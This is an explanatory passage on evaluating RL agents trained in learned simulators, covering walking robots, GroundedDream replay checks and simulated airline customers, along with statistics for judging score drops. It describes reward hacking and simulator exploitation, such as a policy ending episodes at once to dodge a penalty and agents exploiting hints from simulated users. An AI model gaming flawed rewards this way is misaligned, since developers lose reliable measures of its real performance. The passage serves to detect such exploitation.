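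### Policies that end the episode

To see whether broader data would help, Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model, including movements by failed policies and random motion. Singh trained a new five-headed simulator on them and then trained a policy inside it for 2,000 updates. Imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1, and the walking score in the physics model fell from 0.017 to 0.000. According to Singh, the policy learned to end the episode immediately because the disagreement penalty outweighed any reward for walking.

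An invented example shows why falling early would raise the total reward. If walking earns 1 point per step and the penalty subtracts 1.5, each step loses half a point, so a 228-step episode scores −114 and a one-step episode scores −0.5. Unless falling itself carries a large penalty, the best policy is to fall immediately.

If Singh's explanation is right, the algorithm successfully optimised a bad objective. It was maximising reward minus the penalty, and ending the episode increased that total, so a better algorithm would have reached one-step episodes sooner. The policy's walking alone would suggest an optimisation failure, because it was poor in the physics simulator throughout and the policy did not walk in its own simulator either. The household agent in Wang's experiment also stopped doing its task, but it earned far less reward than it could have, so that was an optimisation failure.

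Singh reports no penalised returns for this run, so the explanation remains likely but unproven. It could be tested by running a walking policy in the same simulator and calculating its penalised return. If walking scores higher than ending the episode, the algorithm missed a better solution and the run was an optimisation failure.

The penalty was so large because the heads disagreed so much. While Li and colleagues' policy was in control, average disagreement was 0.46 in the released simulator and between 1.08 and 2.04 in those that Singh trained from scratch. The same $\lambda$ therefore produced a penalty at least twice as large. Singh traced part of the problem to choosing a poor scale for the state's 45 numbers and stopping training after about a tenth of one pass through the data, which left the simulator undertrained.

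Better training might not make the penalty reliable. Singh's earlier paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), found that disagreement in the released network ranked errors well but was far too small. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within a range that should have contained 68%. The shortfall grew with each imagined step, so no single value of $\lambda$ could correct it.

### Training runs that broke down

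Singh then returned to the released simulator and made 18 copies fine-tuned on data from the physics model, most of them for 5 to 160 steps. Singh trained two or three policies in each copy, 40 in all, and counted a copy as failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15 for walking. Thirteen copies failed. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to stop the simulator producing walking policies.

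Training broke down altogether for three of the 40 policies, as it did for many of RAGEN's language agents. One of the three was trained in a copy whose other two policies scored 0.499 and 0.413. That simulator could evidently produce a policy that walked, so the breakdown looks like an optimisation failure in one unlucky run. The other two breakdowns are harder to classify because the remaining policies in their copies scored only between 0.081 and 0.198, so the simulator may have been the cause.

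### Running a policy that already walks

Before training a policy in a simulator, a developer can check the simulator by running a reference policy in it. Singh ran Li and colleagues' policy in each simulator and recorded how often it fell and how well it followed commands. The table gives command following as a percentage of the policy's tracking reward in the physics model. The errors are for the simulators' predictions of held-out physics data.

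| Simulator | Error at 1 step | Error at 8 steps | Error at 100 steps | Imagined falls (%) | Tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0 | 87 |
| 6 million transitions | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.393 | 23 | 30 |
| 6 million, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 39 | 47 |

The simulator trained for twice as long predicted the physics more accurately than the released one at all three distances. Yet a policy that walks in the physics model fell in 39% of the longer-trained simulator's imagined episodes.

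All 18 fine-tuned copies predicted better than the released simulator at 1 and 8 steps, although 13 failed. Singh ranked the 19 simulators by how well their policies walked and compared this order with the order given by each check. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. The correlation was 0.79 for the reference policy's tracking reward and 0.84 for the heads' disagreement while that policy walked. For 8-step error it was about −0.4, so simulators with lower error tended to produce worse policies.

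Singh had registered the analysis in advance, committing the rules for each verdict before training any of these policies. The registered main questions did not include the reference policy. They asked whether 100-step error predicts walking, and whether two other measures of a simulator's predictions do so better than short-range error. The data settled none of them. The comparisons with the reference policy were registered as secondary questions. Its tracking reward and the heads' disagreement both clearly beat 8-step error, while the share of imagined falls gave no clear result. (The registration dates come from Singh's own records.)

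The check may have done well by measuring little more than each simulator's distance from the released one. All 19 simulators descend from that simulator, and more fine-tuning moved them further from it. The check might do worse on simulators with different origins. The 8-step error was also a weak baseline, because it ranked the simulators partly in reverse order.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a simulator is safe to train in. Tracking differed by only a few percentage points among the 19 simulators, and falls were rare in all of them, so a simple pass mark would have missed most of the failures. The check also requires an existing reference policy, which a new robot may not have. A developer without one could have used prediction error at 368 steps. The three simulators with the lowest 368-step error had an average walking score only 0.07 below that of the best three, while the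 three with the lowest 8-step error had all failed.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Singh does not know why more accurate simulators gave worse policies, but earlier work shows that this can happen. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) altered the last layer of a network that predicted the movements of a simulated cart-pole. The network's one-step predictions became slightly more accurate, but the reward of a controller using it fell from 176 to 98. A small error at one critical moment hardly affected the average accuracy but changed what the controller did.

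Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average accuracy is the wrong target for this reason. They propose choosing the simulator $\widehat M$ that minimises

$$\max_{\pi}\,\big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat M)\big|,$$

where $V_\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect and $M$ is the real environment. This is the largest transfer gap, in either direction, that any policy could have. The reference-policy check looks at the gap for a single policy, whereas training searches through many and favours those that the simulator overrates.

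### Replaying imagined actions in GroundedDream

In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) check the policy's rewards during training. Their learned simulator generates video of a robot arm from a starting image and the arm's planned movements. A policy trains in this simulator, and a separate classifier labels the resulting video as a success or failure at the task. They compare an ordinary video simulator with one they refined to predict the outcomes of actions more accurately.

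To check the rewards, they record the policy's actions in the generated video, replay them in a physics simulator from the same starting state, and see whether the task succeeds. When a checkpoint is tested in two simulators, the policy can react differently in each. Replay keeps the actions the same, so if the simulator's result differs from the reward, the error comes from the video or the classifier.

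The table shows how well the two verdicts agree when the arm's task is to put a bowl on a plate. The measure is macro-F1, which weights successes and failures equally and reaches 100 when every verdict matches.

| Training round | Ordinary simulator | Refined simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.36 | 69.99 |
| 25 | 68.41 | 73.18 |
| 50 | 80.33 | 86.17 |

Agreement rose with both simulators, whereas it should have fallen if the policy had increasingly exploited false rewards. This evidence is not conclusive, because a better policy may produce attempts that are easier to judge. Macro-F1 also combines false successes with missed successes, and a policy could exploit only the false successes. Some of the disagreement comes from the classifier, which mistook 24 of 224 failures for successes even on video from the physics simulator.

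Success rates in physics are also evidence against serious over-optimisation. On the bowl task, the policy succeeded in 42% of trials before this training. Over three training runs, it averaged 72.7% after training in the ordinary simulator and 88.0% after training in the refined one. On a real robot, average success over four tasks rose from 31% to 39% with the ordinary simulator and to 51% with the refined one. The ordinary simulator helped even though it tended to overestimate how often policies succeed.

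Replay would probably be less useful for a walking robot, because small differences in balance quickly change what the same commands do. When Singh replayed recorded joint commands in the physics model, the simulated robot's movements stayed close to the recording for about half a second. After two seconds, they had drifted so far that assuming the robot had never changed position or speed would have been more accurate.

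## Other reasons for a drop, and the checks that rule them out

The replay check in *GroundedDream* works because a robot arm can repeat the same movements in a second simulator. An airline agent can't usefully repeat its messages to a second simulated customer, because that customer may reply differently, so its developer has to start from the two score curves. If the score on the matched simulator (A) holds steady while the score on the mismatched one (B) falls, the agent may have learned to exploit A. Alternatively, it may have lost a skill that A never required, B may be faulty, or the fall may be due to chance. If B is too similar to A, an agent can be over-optimised without its score on B falling.

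### Losing a skill that the simulator never requires

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent can lose a skill in a simulator that has no flaws. The paper calls the cause policy confounding. A trained policy behaves so regularly that it creates spurious correlations in its own experience and comes to rely on them.

The main example is a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gets 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it.

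While the agent is still exploring, it needs that memory. Once trained, it always takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one, so its position alone tells it which goal is right. If the two colours are equally common,

$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{upper route}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{green} \mid \operatorname{do}(\text{upper route})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The left-hand probability applies when the agent chose the route itself. The "do" on the right means something else put the agent there, so its position gives no information about the colour. As long as the agent follows its usual policy, remembering the signal adds no reward, and the network can stop using it.

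Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which slides the agent from one route to the other. Averaged over ten training runs, the score in the icy maze rose and then fell, while the score in the training maze stayed high. LOGIGEN's two curves showed the same pattern. The training maze had the correct rules and rewards, and an agent could have walked from one route to the other without any ice, so this is over-optimisation as defined here, but without simulator exploitation.

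More varied experience prevented the fall. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, did well in both mazes when it kept its last 100,000 steps, but its score in the icy maze fell when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the fall in this maze, but not in another, where the agent has to collect a key before opening a door. These are toy problems, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the same thing happens in realistic ones.

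It could plausibly happen to an airline agent. Suppose the agent always verifies the customer's identity at the start of a conversation, so it can stop checking when it issues a refund. A customer who switches to a relative's booking halfway through would then get a refund that the agent should have refused.

Transcripts are the best way to tell exploitation from a lost skill. In later checkpoints, an exploiting agent does something more often, such as asking a question that draws out hints, while an agent that has lost a skill does something less often, such as asking for the reservation number.

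The developer can then change the suspected quirk in A and retest the early and late checkpoints. For example, if A seems to give hints in response to a certain question, the developer can instruct it to stop. If the late checkpoint's advantage vanishes, that advantage depended on the hints. But a lost skill can produce a similar result, because an agent that no longer asks for reservation numbers will also do worse once A stops volunteering them. To check for this, the developer can insert the missing request into the late checkpoint's conversations with B. If the score with B recovers, the agent had lost the habit of asking and needs more varied customers in training.

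### A test simulator that is harder or faulty

An agent's score can change by several points even when the agent stays the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same GPT-4o agent on the 115 retail tasks of *τ-bench* and changed only the language model playing the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success (%) | Standard deviation over three runs |
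|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

The difference between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

The researchers also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of these tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five simulated conversations had succeeded. This selection guarantees a simulated average of 50%, so the agent's 45.2% success rate with American participants should be compared with that figure, not with the 67.8% in the table.

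That small overall difference results from larger ones that partly cancel out. Within a difficulty level, success with people differed from simulated success by 15.1 points on average. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Repeating the simulation would probably have produced some of this change too, because a task that fails five times out of five probably failed partly by chance and would do better in new runs.

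Results with people also depend on which people take part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated scores differed from the human scores by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

A simulated customer can be too easy or too hard. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, most general-purpose models were too easy, but four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people made the agent look worse than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialised models' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. One of them, UserLM-8B, averaged 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers) per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service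 agent. A developer who chose it as B for its human-like style could mistake its errors for a weakness in the agent.

A simulated user that leaves out task requirements can make a good agent appear to fail. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of the task's requirements, ended the conversation properly, avoided basic errors such as copying out its instructions, and passed at least one of three tests for natural writing. Their new simulator produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one, the fine-tuned simulator from the Berkeley experiment. Unnatural writing also makes a conversation invalid, so these figures don't show how often a missing requirement made the task impossible.

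Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. The customer alone was responsible for 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people. Since real customers make many mistakes, a developer shouldn't try to remove every customer mistake from B.

A reference policy, which Singh used to check learned simulators, also helps to detect a faulty B. The developer should run it alongside each checkpoint, because a company may update the model behind B between tests. If the reference policy's score falls too, B has probably changed.

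### When comparing checkpoints removes the problem

A constant rate of faults in B cannot cause a drop, but a rising one can. Suppose B spoils a share $e(t)$ of conversations with the checkpoint saved at step $t$, for example by giving the wrong order number, and the agent always fails those. If it succeeds in a share $q(t)$ of the others, then

$$J_B(t) = \big(1 - e(t)\big)\,q(t).$$

If $e$ stays constant, $J_B$ can fall only if $q$ falls. But if $q$ stays at 70% while $e$ rises from 10% to 25%, $J_B$ falls from 63% to 52.5%, even though the agent is just as good as before when B behaves properly.

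B may make more errors with later checkpoints for several reasons. If training makes conversations longer, B has more chances to deviate from its instructions. If training changes the agent's style, a simulator trained on conversations with older chatbots may have seen few examples of the new style. B may also respond better to some agents than to others.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested this last possibility by instructing a simulated user to favour one agent, excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. The favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of four existing methods for evaluating simulators detected it. The paper's new method did detect it when every conversation with the favoured agent was biased, scoring 0.99 at telling biased sets of conversations from unbiased ones, where guessing scores 0.5. When only a tenth of those conversations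 were biased, it scored 0.55.

The researchers created this bias deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common such favouritism is. The bias matters most when the agent's score depends on the user's reactions. With a database check like the one in *τ-bench*, it can raise the score only by changing what happens in the conversation.

To check for a rising error rate, the developer can take failed conversations from an early and a late checkpoint, hide which checkpoint each came from, and have someone record who caused each failure. If B's errors have become more common, they may explain the drop. But the developer shouldn't simply delete those conversations, because a late checkpoint that asks confusing questions may have provoked the errors, and it might confuse real customers too.

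### How much a 10-point drop could be chance

Suppose the success rate on B falls from 60% to 50%, measured with one conversation on each of 100 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for judging such a difference. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.07,$$

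or 7 points. The 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 7, which runs from −3.7 to 23.7 points. The data are compatible with a very large drop, and also with a small improvement.

If both checkpoints attempted the same 100 tasks, the developer can compare them task by task. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Late checkpoint succeeds | Late checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint succeeds** | 42 | 18 |
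| **Early checkpoint fails** | 8 | 32 |

The totals are still 60 and 50, but only 26 tasks changed. The standard error now depends on how many tasks changed:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(0.18 + 0.08) - (0.18 - 0.08)^2}{100}} = 0.05.$$

The interval narrows to between 0.2 and 19.8 points, which just excludes zero. The result is still borderline, because a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time if each of the 26 changes were equally likely to go either way.

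Pairing helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out when the developer subtracts one checkpoint's result from the other's. If success on a task at one checkpoint were independent of success at the other, about 50 tasks would change outcome and the standard error would still be 7 points.

Pairing does not remove the randomness within each conversation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from the randomness in which tasks are in the test, and notes that developers can measure it directly by repeating the same task. Averaging the repeats also reduces its effect on the score. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, running each task twice cuts the variance of a score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. The developer should average the repeats for each task before calculating the error, because four conversations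 on one task provide less information than four on different tasks. Similar tasks also provide less information than unrelated ones, and Miller found that accounting for groups of similar tasks tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Setting the agent's temperature to zero does not eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software repairs, for 60,000 attempts in all. Under identical settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied at a temperature of zero. Lowering the temperature can also affect the agent's ability. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. These tests had no simulated user, which would add further variation.

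### Chance in training and in the choice of a peak

A narrow confidence interval can show that one checkpoint is worse than another, but it doesn't show that training the same way again would produce the same drop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warned that researchers were drawing conclusions from too few training runs, and recent work with language models supports this concern. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the effect under study, each statistically significant by itself. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports standard deviations between training runs that were mostly 1 to 3 points but reached 6.9 on coding tasks.

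*MLToolBench* (2026) has a better design. The researchers trained agents three times with each of two methods, tested the final checkpoint of every run, and never used test scores to choose a run or checkpoint. On familiar kinds of tasks, the new method, SPICE, averaged 68.7% and the simpler method 47.9%. On unfamiliar kinds, SPICE's lead shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0, but each of its runs still beat every run of the simpler method. If the methods were equally good, all three SPICE runs would beat all three others by chance one time in 20. All the runs started from the same partly trained model, so differences between runs of the same method reflect only the randomness of the reinforcement learning.

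Choosing the peak after seeing the curve can make performance appear to drop when it hasn't changed. Suppose an agent's true success rate on B is 60% at all ten checkpoints, and the developer tests each checkpoint on a separate set of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores is about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the curve will appear to fall by about 7.5 points from its peak to the last checkpoint. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint makes this false drop smaller but does not remove it.

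*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a blog post about a small language model that plays the word game Wordle, describes a drop in true score that disappeared. The author wanted a policy that scored higher on a flawed measure of play while its true score fell. One policy passed this test, with a true score 0.051 lower than its starting model's. The author then found that the policies had been playing with different secret words. All of them used the same random seed, but the program drew on it for both the secret words and the guesses, so the words diverged after games of different lengths. The author fixed this and trained the policy again twice, having lost its saved weights. The retrained policies' true scores differed from the starting model's by −0.002 and +0.002.

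The author calls this the winner's curse, meaning that a result selected for passing a noisy test was probably lucky. Both the training and the test had changed, so it isn't clear which caused the original drop. A saved list of tasks is a safer basis for comparing checkpoints than a shared random seed, which does not guarantee the same tasks.

### A second simulator too similar to the first

Similarity between A and B can hide a real problem, whereas the other explanations make a drop on B look worse than it is. The role-playing simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* were all the same language model with different prompts. A developer who trained with one and tested on another as B would have missed most of the difference between assistants that the fine-tuned simulators revealed.

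Changing a simulator's temperature or prompt may therefore not be enough, and two models from different companies can still share habits such as volunteering information too readily. To see how similar A and B are, the developer can run one frozen policy with both and compare their habits. Zhou and colleagues use a simple formula to compare simulators with people, and it would work equally well for two simulators. If a habit appears at rates $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

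$$100 \times \frac{2\min(a,b)}{a+b}.$$

Polite messages made up 49.0% of those from GPT-4o's simulated customer and 15.3% of those from people, which gives a similarity of 48. For short messages, the shares were 1.0% and 29.0%, which gives a similarity of 7. High similarity between A and B on every habit suggests that B is a poor choice. Low similarity is only mildly reassuring, because A and B may share a habit that nobody measured, as the three Cambridge callers did.

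A more direct test is to plant a known fault. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work, to judge methods for evaluating simulators. Three earlier methods detected five or six of them, and the one adapted from Zhou and colleagues detected none, so a simulator can score well for realism and still have a serious fault. The paper's own method detected all ten, though the researchers had also chosen the faults.

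A developer can plant a fault in the agent instead, for example by instructing it never to ask for a reservation number. If this agent does as well with B as with A, then testing with B cannot reveal that fault, so a flat curve on B is no evidence that the trained agent is free of it.

### A practical protocol

Together, these checks make a test that a developer could run on an airline agent:

1. **Decide in advance what to measure.** Fix the tasks, the scoring rule, the checkpoints and the smallest drop that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the developer needs about 385 tasks per checkpoint if the results are independent. About 200 are enough with pairing as effective as in the example above.

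2. **Use several unlike simulators.** One could be a general-purpose model from a different company, another a model trained on real conversations, and another a customer with handwritten rules who is terse and reveals little. If the score falls with all of them, a fault in one is an unlikely explanation. If it falls with only one, the developer should read that simulator's transcripts before blaming the agent. *MIMESIS* tested three versions of an agent with nine user models, and the versions came out in the same order every time.

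3. **Run a reference policy on every simulator.** It should attempt the same tasks during the same period as the checkpoints.

4. **Train in both directions.** Train a second policy on B and test both policies on both simulators. If the second policy does well on B, then B is not impossibly hard, and the first policy's low score there needs another explanation. If each policy does best on its own simulator, both may be fitted to their training. If the second policy does well on both, B is probably the better simulator to train on. The experiment by Bao and colleagues, in which each policy's early advantage on its own simulator disappeared, had only 34 test tasks and one training run for each simulator.

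5. **Repeat the training.** Three runs with different random seeds are a reasonable minimum. The developer should report the drop in each run, using checkpoints chosen in advance, because an average could hide one run that collapsed and two that did not.

6. **Finish with a small test on people.** The early and late checkpoints should both attempt the kind of subset that Zhou and colleagues recommend, with easy and hard tasks from each area of the business. The developer should assign participants at random and not tell them which version they have.

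With 100 human conversations per checkpoint, the developer can reliably detect only a drop of about 20 points, or somewhat less if pairing by task helps. The test will often miss a moderate decline. The participants should resemble the airline's customers, because success varied so much between speakers of different dialects.

The developer should also ask participants whether the agent solved their problem. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Participants may not notice that the agent broke an airline rule, so their answers can't replace the database check. But if the late checkpoint passes the check as often as the early one and satisfies fewer people, the scoring may be at fault, and changing the simulated customer would not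 have revealed this.
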